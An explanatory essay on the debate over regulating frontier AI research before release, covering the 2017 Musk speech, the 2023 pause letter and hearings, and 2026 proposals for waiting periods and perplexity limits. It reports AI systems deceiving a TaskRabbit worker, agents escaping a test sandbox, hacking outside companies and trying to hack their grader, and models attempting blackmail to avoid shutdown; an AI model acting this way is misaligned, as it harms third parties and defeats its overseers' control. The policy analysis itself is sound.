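# Should AI research be regulated before its results are released? The debate over existential risk

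## What regulating AI research means and how the argument began

The debate over regulating AI research concerns work that the public has not yet seen. Under much of technology law, courts or agencies act after a product on sale has harmed people. Some heads of AI companies, scientists and legislators think this is too slow for the most advanced systems, because such a system could do catastrophic damage while it is still inside the company that built it. Some critics call the danger speculative, others want to regulate products but leave research free, and others distrust the people who give the warnings. Most of the dispute is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which only a few companies can afford to build.

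### The stages of a model's life

Work on a frontier model starts when researchers think of a new method, or a bigger version of an old one, and try it on small models. Sometimes they publish the results. This is research in the ordinary sense, and a university group with a modest budget can do much of it. A rule at this stage would have to govern experiments or publications.

The training run comes next, and it is more like an industrial project. Over weeks or months, the developer processes huge amounts of text and other data on thousands of specialised chips, while software adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it responds. Engineers count the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Most researchers regard the total computation in a run as a good proxy for the resulting model's power, according to *FAQs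 about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. A legislature could therefore set a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a developer must notify a regulator, obtain a licence or admit an auditor before the run begins.

After training a model, the developer tests it. OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that May. According to the official record of the hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he said the company ran its own evaluations, brought in outsiders to provoke the model into misbehaving (a practice called red teaming) and looked for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's published account of GPT-4 reported that the model, suitably prompted, tricked a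 worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a Captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. A rule at the testing stage could require particular tests or independent testers, or oblige the developer to give its results to the government.

A developer can use a model before releasing it. Its staff can have the model write software, run experiments or help build the next model. This internal deployment usually overlaps with testing and can last for months. A company may also decide to use a model only internally and never release it, and outsiders may not learn that it exists. Rules for internal deployment could require the company to report what the model does, protect it against theft, or restrict its access to outside networks.

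Release makes the model available to other people, either as a service that runs on the developer's computers or as weights that anyone can download. This difference affects enforcement, because a company can quickly change or withdraw a service but cannot recall weights once others have downloaded them. Familiar consumer law, such as labelling rules, liability for damage and licences to sell, fits this stage best.

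The boundaries are less clear in practice. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee pressed Altman about Jukebox, an OpenAI program that imitated the style of known musicians. Altman answered that Jukebox was a "research release" rather than a product. Blackburn was unimpressed and brought up Napster, the file-sharing service that had cost musicians a lot of money. A company can evidently release something publicly and still call it research, so a law that exempted "research" without defining it would give companies considerable say over what was exempt.

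### What a rule on research could restrict

Regulating research, in the most literal sense, means limiting what scientists may study or publish. Such limits would apply at the idea stage, and to universities as much as to companies. The Future of Life Institute cites a precedent from biology. Scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources) because of possible hazards, and at the Asilomar conference of 1975 leading researchers and government experts prohibited some experiments and drew up rules for the rest. Some AI results might lead legislators to consider similar limits. In 2022 researchers showed that a model meant to generate medicines could also generate novel biochemical weapons. But the institute used Asilomar to defend a much narrower measure, a pause on the largest training runs, and expressly said it did not want to stop all AI research and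 development.

Duties on large training runs apply only to companies that cross a threshold, which few have the means to do, so a professor remains free to study what she likes. Setting the threshold is difficult. A legislature can define it by computation, which a developer knows roughly before training starts, or by capability, which nobody can measure until the model exists. Computation is easier to check, but it is only a proxy, and a better training method could produce a more dangerous model with less computation.

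Duties on models that a company uses only internally are different again, because training is over and there is no customer to protect. The argument for them is that a model has its abilities once training ends, regardless of the launch date. A model that can break into computer networks can do so from its developer's own machines. However, such duties would expose a private firm's daily work, including its trade secrets, to the state, and the firm could fairly ask why it must account for a tool it has not sold.

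Opponents of "regulating research" often have in mind limits on study and publication, while most supporters of rules before release want duties that apply to training runs or internal use. A strong objection to limiting scientific inquiry may therefore be a rather weak objection to a duty to report a very expensive training run.

### Existential risk, alignment and recursive self-improvement

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control of its future. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or very large damage that humanity would survive, and each law that uses the idea sets its own threshold. Someone can support rules before release because of catastrophic risk alone and still think extinction is far-fetched.

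Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, described a failure of alignment to US governors in 2017, in a session transcribed by The Singju Post. In his example, an AI told to maximise the value of a share portfolio could buy defence shares, bet against consumer goods and then start a war. It might, for instance, hack an airline's routing system to send a passenger plane over a war zone, then tip off the forces below that an enemy aircraft was overhead. Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, thought that such fears came from people projecting their own nature onto machines. In NPR's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he linked the desire to dominate to testosterone, which AI systems will not have, and said that it does not come with intelligence. This is a fair answer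 to stories about power-hungry robots, but it does not quite address Musk's example, in which the AI pursues only the goal its owner gave it. Musk stressed that the example was hypothetical, and he gave no evidence that any AI system in 2017 could have carried it out.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors, which then do the research for the next generation. Such a loop would run during internal deployment. A company might develop several generations of models before it released one, and a regulator who waited for a release would miss the generations in between. This is why people who expect such a loop care so much about unreleased work. Whether the loop would speed up or soon run out of easy improvements is a separate question.

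### Musk and the governors, 2017

Musk's appeal to the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island, on 15 July 2017 was an early and prominent request for rules on AI before it causes harm. He said that governments usually set up a regulatory agency only after bad things happen, the public protests and companies resist for many years. He considered this delay tolerable for car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food, because they harmed some individuals but not society as a whole. He called AI a risk to civilisation itself, and *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (Morris, 2017) quotes him as saying that by the time government reacts, "it's too late".

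He then argued that a company that slows down alone will lose to a rival and its shareholders will question the delay, so only a regulator can make every company pause at once. This second argument would apply to any serious danger, not just extinction, that a company could reduce only by falling behind.

Musk offered the governors little evidence. He told them that he had access to the most advanced AI and that it ought to worry people, but he went on to describe only public achievements: AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind that had beaten the world's best player at the board game Go, and robots that learned to walk within hours.

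Governor John Hickenlooper of Colorado, a Democrat, asked Musk how leaders should approach something so large, and Musk advised them to learn as much as possible. Governor Doug Ducey of Arizona, a Republican who had spent much of his time in office removing regulations, was more sceptical. He was surprised to hear a call for rules "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". He repeated an analogy he had heard, that if someone invented a colourless, odourless, explosive gas, people would demand a ban, and then nobody would have natural gas. He asked what type of regulation Musk wanted, beyond slowing down.

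Musk replied that the government should set up an ordinary regulatory agency, which would first learn what AI developers were doing and then write safety rules. He expected companies to complain that the work would move to China, but he thought they would be wrong, since Boeing still built aircraft in America under American regulators. Musk did not say what the rules should be, which was Ducey's question and is still the hardest one for anybody who wants to regulate research. Earlier in the session, Musk had told the governors that regulations are "immortal" unless somebody goes and kills them, and had recalled the days when a person with a lantern had to walk ahead of a motor car.

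In August Musk narrowed his request, saying on a Tesla earnings call that insight is different from oversight and that he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI. Korosec (2017) quoted the remarks in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*. They came after Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg, other technology magnates and some roboticists had criticised his speech to the governors. Hickenlooper drew a practical lesson from the governors' meeting that seems stronger than Musk's own examples. He told NPR that once an industry has grown up, everyone in it has a self-interest, and regulation means taking something away from somebody who already has it.

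### The pause letter, the Senate hearing and the extinction statement, 2023

The demand became more specific in March 2023, soon after GPT-4 appeared. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, with outside audits, to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures by 29 March, and the count later passed 30,000. Pranksters had faked some of the early signatures.

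Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern machine learning, wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. He explained that he signed because progress had accelerated unexpectedly and the public needed protection that did not yet exist.

In 2017, Musk wanted government to examine AI before acting. The 2023 signatories wanted a six-month halt to training systems "more powerful than GPT-4," a stage well before any product, but no pause followed. Within days of the proposal, the institute conceded that the quoted phrase had no settled meaning and suggested a threshold of computation as one way to apply it. It also admitted that the governance measures it hoped for would take longer than six months, so the figure looks more like a starting point for negotiations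 than an estimate of the time needed.

Altman had complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Testifying before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023, he made a different proposal. He suggested that the government might license the "development and release" of models above a threshold of capabilities. When Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for concrete reforms, Altman listed a new agency that could grant and withdraw licences, safety tests that a model must pass before deployment "into the world", and audits by independent experts. One of the tests would check whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.

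Altman's plan had a gap. He tied the tests to deployment in the outside world, but a model able to escape is dangerous as soon as somebody runs it, so a developer would need the result of that test before using the model internally. He also did not explain how an agency could know the capabilities of a model that nobody had yet trained. He was answering aloud with little time, so perhaps his exact wording should not count for too much. He did tell Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing because of what future systems might do as the field approached artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), not because of what the models of 2023 could do.

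But Altman also said that OpenAI released its models early and often so that people and institutions could find their faults while the systems were still weak. He said that building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once would not go well. If he was right, a rule that delays release adds a risk, because it lengthens the period in which only the developer knows what the model can do.

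The other witnesses proposed rules for the release and use of AI instead. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs before anyone offered a system to 100 million people, and access for independent scientists before wide release. Christina Montgomery of IBM urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Senator Lindsey Graham, thinking of how nuclear plants are licensed, pressed her on whether AI tools should need a licence, and she conceded that some potentially should.

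Extinction got little attention that day. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, and Altman talked about jobs in his reply.

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, along with the heads of three leading laboratories: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The organisation noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that leaders of Meta, Facebook's parent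 company, had not signed.

The organisers kept the statement short to make it easier to voice the worry and to let those who shared it see how many others did. This also allowed people who disagreed about every possible law to sign. The signatures are good evidence that leading figures in the field were concerned about extinction, but not of how likely extinction is. They also do not settle whether a law should apply to training, to internal use or only to products.

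### The laboratories' change of position

When Altman next testified in Congress, in May 2025, the senators were mainly interested in the race with China. According to Fortune (2025), he stressed that ill-considered regulations must not leave American AI "slowed down". Opposing bad rules does not strictly contradict his earlier plan for a licensing agency, but his emphasis had changed a great deal.

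The debate shifted again in 2026, when models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. Leaders of the top laboratories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, now ask for limits on their own unreleased work. Their requests have sharpened a disagreement among four camps. Supporters of pre-release rules want developers to have legal duties during training, testing and internal deployment, because the worst harm could come before a model is sold. A more radical camp wants to halt or ban the most advanced research until someone can show that it is safe. A third camp would regulate what companies sell and how people use it, but not research. The fourth thinks that warnings of extinction mainly serve the companies whose leaders issue them, or distract from harm that AI is already doing.

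## The case for rules that apply before release

The argument for rules before release has four premises:

1. A model can do serious harm while it is still inside the company that built it.
2. Nobody can undo some of the harms that an advanced model could do.
3. Competition punishes a company that slows down alone.
4. Legislatures take longer to pass a law than developers take to build a new generation of models.

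Supporters conclude that governments should make binding rules for unreleased models now. Each of the four claims supports a different part of that conclusion, and only the claim about harm inside the laboratory justifies going beyond ordinary safety law. Versions of all four appear in the essays that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published in 2026.

### What each premise supports

Irreversible harm is a reason to act before an accident instead of compensating people afterwards. Victims can collect damages only if they are alive to claim them and the company has enough money to pay. After a large enough disaster, neither would be true. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law and add regulation to it. In a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on his site, thezvi, he disagrees with people who think liability alone is enough.

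Medicines can do irreversible harm, and the usual remedy is approval before sale, which is roughly what Gary Marcus proposed for AI in 2023. So the premise that AI could do irreversible harm justifies only a strict check before release. Drug regulators do control one kind of research, trials on people, because the trials themselves can injure people. The same reasoning applies to AI research only if training, testing or internal use can hurt outsiders.

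The premise about competition is the reason for making the rules compulsory. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever its rivals do, even though all might prefer that everyone slowed down. Musk made much the same point in 2017, and it applies at every stage of a model's life. Anthropic has postponed its next big training run by at least six weeks without any law requiring it, so a company can evidently slow down a little by itself, but perhaps not by much.

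Because legislation is slow, lawmakers have reason to start before anyone has proved the danger. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. He wrote that in four years AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Amodei was still offering "an early outline" of a law three and a half years and several generations of models after Altman asked senators for a licensing agency.

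However, a legislature that takes years to pass a law may also take years to repair it. This premise therefore gives much more support to a law that sets general duties and lets an agency adjust the details than to one with fixed technical limits.

The case for regulating unreleased work depends on the premise that a model can do harm while it is still inside the laboratory. It could do so in at least three ways: it could attack outside networks, thieves could steal it, or it could help build a more dangerous successor before anyone understood either model. If a model were harmless until outsiders could use it, the other three premises would still justify strict, compulsory rules on release, passed early, but laboratories could carry on as before.

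According to Axios, OpenAI revealed on 21 July 2026 that its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. The breach is good evidence that a model can affect people outside the lab while it is still being tested, but the claim that such a model could do catastrophic damage is still a forecast.

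### The academic root

Soon after the pause letter, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) set out the academic version of the argument in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as university and think-tank researchers, though not all of them necessarily endorsed every claim. They gave three reasons why frontier models might need their own regulation. Dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, and developers may fail to detect them. Once a model is in wide use, its developer struggles to prevent misuse. Capabilities can also spread rapidly, which helps people get around the original developer's safeguards.

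Unexpected capabilities can be a problem while a model is still in the laboratory. Misuse by customers begins at release, and so does most proliferation, unless somebody steals the model first. Anderljung and colleagues define a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that *could* have dangerous capabilities. The definition applies whether or not the model has them, because many precautions have to come before anyone knows. Their examples of such capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, hacking on a catastrophic scale, and evading human control through deception. The 2022 drug-discovery model that generated toxic molecules falls outside the definition because it did only one thing. The paper leaves such narrow systems to more targeted laws.

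Defining the models by what they could do lets a regulator act in time, but it also covers models that turn out to be harmless. The paper says that the foundation models in use in 2023 did not yet appear to have such dangerous capabilities, and it acknowledges that its definition is too imprecise for a statute. It suggests starting with models trained on a very large amount of computation and refining the scope later.

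In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. They wanted bodies to set safety standards, a requirement that developers register and report so that governments could see what they were doing, and some means of enforcement. Most of their minimum standards concerned the decision to deploy a model and what the developer should do afterwards. They raised the strongest pre-release rules only tentatively. They proposed licensing as one option for deployment and only "potentially" for development, and they expected frontier models to need stricter practices in time, such as assessing risks before training and avoiding large jumps in capability between generations.

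### The employees' letter and Amodei's first essay

Three years later, employees of frontier AI companies took up the argument in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei. Willison (2026) later gave a total of 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

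The open letter from frontier lab employees, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, opens with the leading companies' belief that they "could be close to automating AI research". The signatories found it hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

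This request was more cautious than the 2023 letter's. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, and did not ask anybody to stop. Someone could sign the request and still oppose every proposed bill. But the signatories work for the companies whose unreleased research is in question, so their belief that automated research may be close deserves some weight.

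In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks has time to keep up. He specified that this did not mean halting training or technical progress. He had been convinced partly by the pace of AI, which had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second reason was the Hugging Face breach, in which a swarm of agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", attacking targets unrelated to its task and trying to hack the system that graded its performance.

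He worried that in six to twelve months a swarm with greater capabilities and similar misalignment could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This worry links harm from inside the laboratory to harm that would be hard to undo. His forecast is a personal judgement rather than a calculation, but it is specific, and readers will be able to check it by September 2027.

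Amodei thought that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because developers had no good use for the extra time. Studying alignment in the models of that period would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can use them to learn how such behaviour arises and how to prevent it. He believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment.

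His plan had three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, who are independent inspectors with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where these agreements raised legal problems. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that "passing laws can take time", and he argued that companies should therefore set standards together in the meantime.

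Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would take evaluators too. Musk posted that "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. But he also said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported. Withholding them would protect people from misuse by customers, but it would not stop a model from breaking out during a test or speeding up work on its successor, the two risks that prompted Amodei to write.

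Governments were less welcoming. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused a slowdown, and China's Global Times newspaper called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The premise about competition applies to countries as well as companies, so a national law alone would solve only part of the problem it describes.

### Five principles for a law

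On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation. With the details that Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) and Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, reported, they are:

1. A company must assess the risks before it trains an advanced model or deploys it internally.
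2. Independent parties must test and audit the model, and the government may block it if it is unsafe.
3. Embedded evaluators must have employee-like access to the company, so that outsiders can verify its claims about safety.
4. A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement, possibly through a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build a more capable one.
5. A company may not train or deploy increasingly capable models unless it meets corresponding safety standards.

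Testing with a power to block could work as an ordinary check before release, but the other principles make little sense unless unreleased models are themselves dangerous. The change is clearest in the principle on risk assessment. Amodei noted that Anthropic had long advocated such assessments for commercially released models, and he now wanted them before training.

He also wanted any federal law to let American states set stricter rules in most areas, and he thought that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued.

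Mowshowitz supports these ideas but doubts that they would constrain companies. On thezvi he asks who would audit a risk assessment and decide whether it was good enough. The value of requiring a report before training depends on someone having the power to reject it. Mowshowitz expects that a company could easily satisfy only the letter of such a rule, and he points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 while keeping another as its own policy.

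### How the waiting period would work

The wait is the most original of the proposals because it regulates a use of the model that customers never see. Amodei was trying to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. He called this "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He wrote that AI cannot do it yet but may be able to in the near future.

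Suppose that a company finishes training a model on 1 March, that the model is more capable than any before it, and that a waiting period starts that day. Until the period ends, the company may not use the model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. Its staff study the model for dangerous abilities or signs of misalignment. The company can use the model in capabilities research from 30 April if the wait is 60 days, or from 30 May if it is 90. Freedom Bunker reports that a qualified agency could extend the period. Any successor that the model helps to build must go through its own waiting period.

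Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, the device that slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is apt, because the wait matters most when AI systems can build their successors fastest. Even if they could design and train a successor in an afternoon, a 60-day wait would allow only about six rounds of improvement a year, and a 90-day wait about four. If a new generation takes many months anyway, the wait adds a modest delay.

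The rule would not limit how much capability increases from one generation to the next, and a few very large jumps could be as dangerous as many small ones. It also would not stop AI from helping with research, because staff could keep using the older models. METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

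The rule's effect would also depend heavily on the agency's power to extend the wait. If the agency could extend it only once, for a stated reason, the rule would still only slow companies down, but an agency that could extend it indefinitely could in effect ban a company from using its best model for research.

Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait. In the example above, its model could start work on 15 March. The company exempts safety research, so a new model can help with alignment immediately. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to let safety research catch up, but somebody has to decide which work counts as safety research, and a technique that makes a model more obedient can easily make it more useful too. Amodei said Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, and that even a short delay prevents a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

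Anthropic chose a 14-day wait, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone. Amodei described the six-week delay to the company's next training run as "very substantial" in a race where the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. On those figures, waiting 60 to 90 days for each model could use up much of Anthropic's lead or put it behind. If the premise about competition is right, we would expect Anthropic to choose a shorter wait for itself than it recommends for everyone. We would expect the same if it simply preferred a gesture that demanded little of it. If Congress proposed a 90-day wait for all companies, Anthropic's decision to support or resist it would help distinguish the two explanations.

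### Pachocki's common limits

A waiting period controls when a model may be used for research. Eight days before Amodei's second essay, Pachocki proposed to limit how capable a model may become in the first place. His essay, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, starts from the part of training in which a model learns to predict text. The model reads text in pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how well it does this on material held back from training, and researchers usually report its logarithm:

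log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log p(token)

Here N is the number of tokens, and p(token) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score is better. With natural logarithms, which are usual, a score of 0.99 means the model gave the right token a probability of about 37 per cent on (geometric) average, and 0.69 means about 50 per cent.

GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91 (lower is better). According to Pachocki, OpenAI's models gained transformative capabilities in mathematics and cybersecurity below 0.8. When the company upgraded to a model at about 0.76, it began to solve open mathematical problems one after another. The score had fallen gradually, but it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which value. Pachocki expected more to appear between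 0.70 and 0.68 and wrote, "I don’t know what those capabilities will be". OpenAI's own measurements thus illustrate the problem of unexpected capabilities that Anderljung and colleagues described.

Pachocki particularly worried that the next sudden advance might come in AI research itself. He thought that as soon as 2027, AI could produce a rapid series of fundamental improvements in this first stage of training, called pretraining. AI would also help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to keep pace. He therefore proposed that developers promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

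A limit on perplexity has a clear advantage over a compute threshold because perplexity reflects many of the gains from better training methods. A developer can also measure perplexity repeatedly during a training run and stop at the agreed value.

Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity has weaknesses as a measure. Companies use different test data, so their scores are not directly comparable, and his own figures came from OpenAI's internal code. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and near that floor a small improvement could mean a large leap in intelligence. Most seriously, perplexity misses advances made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2,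 which OpenAI released almost three years later. A limit on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all the progress made in those years.

Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. But Pachocki set no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* observed, and he named no one to verify compliance. He asked for an industry standard, while Amodei asked for a law. A voluntary standard could take effect sooner, which matters if 2027 is the right date. But it would also leave each company free to break its promise once a rival seemed about to, and the premise about competition suggests that this would eventually happen.

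### Why the companies keep training

Amodei and Pachocki both help run companies that are building the systems they warn about, which seems odd if the danger is as serious as they believe. This raises the question of whether they believe their premises in the strong form needed to justify a new law. It does not show that the premises are false, since people can be right about a danger and still contribute to it.

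Amodei replies that a company that stopped alone would achieve little. In the September essay, he wrote that not building the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits or place AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. He added in November that stopping or pausing development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that by staying in the race, Anthropic can show that responsible practices are possible and press its rivals to copy them, which he calls a race to the top. For example, when new recruits have joined because of some good practice, he tells them to explain this to the companies they turned down. Those companies then tend to become much more interested in the practice.

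This is a reasonable defence against the demand that Anthropic close its laboratory. Its rivals would presumably hire many of its staff and serve its customers, and the risk might hardly fall. The defence explains less well why Anthropic must be at the very front. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field, and says that a race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not leading. A company could accept what he says about a unilateral stop and still choose to train its largest models a little later than its competitors.

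The reply also doesn't say whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if it included all the relevant parties, a question Mowshowitz puts to him on thezvi. Fear of authoritarian states getting ahead would not be a reason to oppose such a pause, because those states would have stopped too. Amodei would have to rely on his other two reasons, the great benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. He has promised that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe this, but Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei believes it now or how he would find out he was wrong.

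## The case for halting or banning the most advanced research

Amodei wants to slow AI development because he believes companies can build very powerful AI safely if they take enough time. Some people who share his fears think slowing down is not enough, since nobody knows how to control a system smarter than its makers. They want governments to ban superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would surpass people at nearly all mental work. Some would also halt the research that leads towards it.

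### Why inspection might not be enough

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has worked on the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s. Its researcher Aaron Scher summarised its case for TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State. He said the field is aiming to build AI far smarter than all humans, and "we don't know how to do that safely". MIRI expects that "it would go catastrophically wrong" if humanity did it with current methods and understanding.

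Developers train a model until it behaves well in the situations they have thought of, rather than writing its goals into the program. Supporters of a halt argue that many different goals could produce the same good behaviour, and that a model cleverer than its examiners may also recognise a test and change its behaviour. When a weak model turns out to have the wrong goals, its developers can switch it off and try again, but a superintelligence might not let them. A regulator would therefore have to judge a superintelligence's safety correctly the first time, using tests that the model may be able to recognise.

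Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, made this argument against Amodei's November proposals. According to Common Dreams, they think regulating models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. Companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI objected that Amodei's waiting periods were too short and would still let progress accelerate dramatically.

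The argument is stronger against certifying a superintelligence than against inspecting the next model. Examiners have caught models trying to deceive them, and in simulations they have seen models try to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid a shutdown, so inspection can evidently find some dangerous models. But it cannot show that a model is safe just because examiners found no problems, and this matters more the more capable the model is than its testers. People who expect capabilities to rise in small steps can hope to notice trouble in time. Pachocki admits that he does not know which abilities will appear next, which makes that hope harder to rely on.

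A second argument for a halt would apply even if developers could prove that their AI systems were perfectly obedient. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty, attributes most of the large-scale risks to AI systems becoming more capable tools. Rapid automation could destabilise economies. A country that could neutralise its rival's deterrent might provoke a first strike, and criminals could mount cyberattacks on a huge scale. The proposal discusses slowing or stopping progress for a significant period, possibly decades, and suggests starting in stages, including locating and monitoring existing AI chips.

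### The demand for proof

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, has called for an indefinite international moratorium, whereas the 2023 pause letter asked for six months. Because an indefinite halt would not expire on its own, those who wanted to resume would have to justify doing so.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the project has "strong public buy-in". The signatories include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist.

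The second condition would let the public refuse superintelligence even if every expert agreed it was safe, for example because people did not want machines to do all the important work. Supporters can reasonably say that a technology that would change everyone's life needs more than the consent of its makers. But the statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition had been met, or how much agreement would count as broad or strong.

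Anthony Aguirre, who heads the institute, wants something closer to a licence. Scripps News summarised his position as requiring developers to demonstrate control before deployment, but Aguirre went further. He said that "before you build an AI system" you should have to show somebody with the power to refuse permission that you can control it, oversee it and stop it from going rogue.

Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a developer would have to prove that its containment, monitoring and shutdown systems are good enough. A regulator could examine those in advance, much as it examines the design of a nuclear plant. If MIRI is right, no developer could currently meet the standard for superintelligence, and Aguirre's rule would amount to a ban on it. But developers could get permission if they learned to meet the standard, and they could already get it for weaker systems. Aguirre says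 he wants to redirect AI development towards useful tools, not to stop it.

In September 2026 he convened a "pro-human assembly" in Washington that brought together Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, who agree on little else. Scripps News reports that the assembly produced the Pro-Human Declaration, which more than a million people have signed. Its principles range from telling people when they are talking to an AI to keeping AI under meaningful human control. Someone could sign it just to support disclosure by chatbots, so its signatures are weaker evidence of support for a ban than the far fewer signatures on the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

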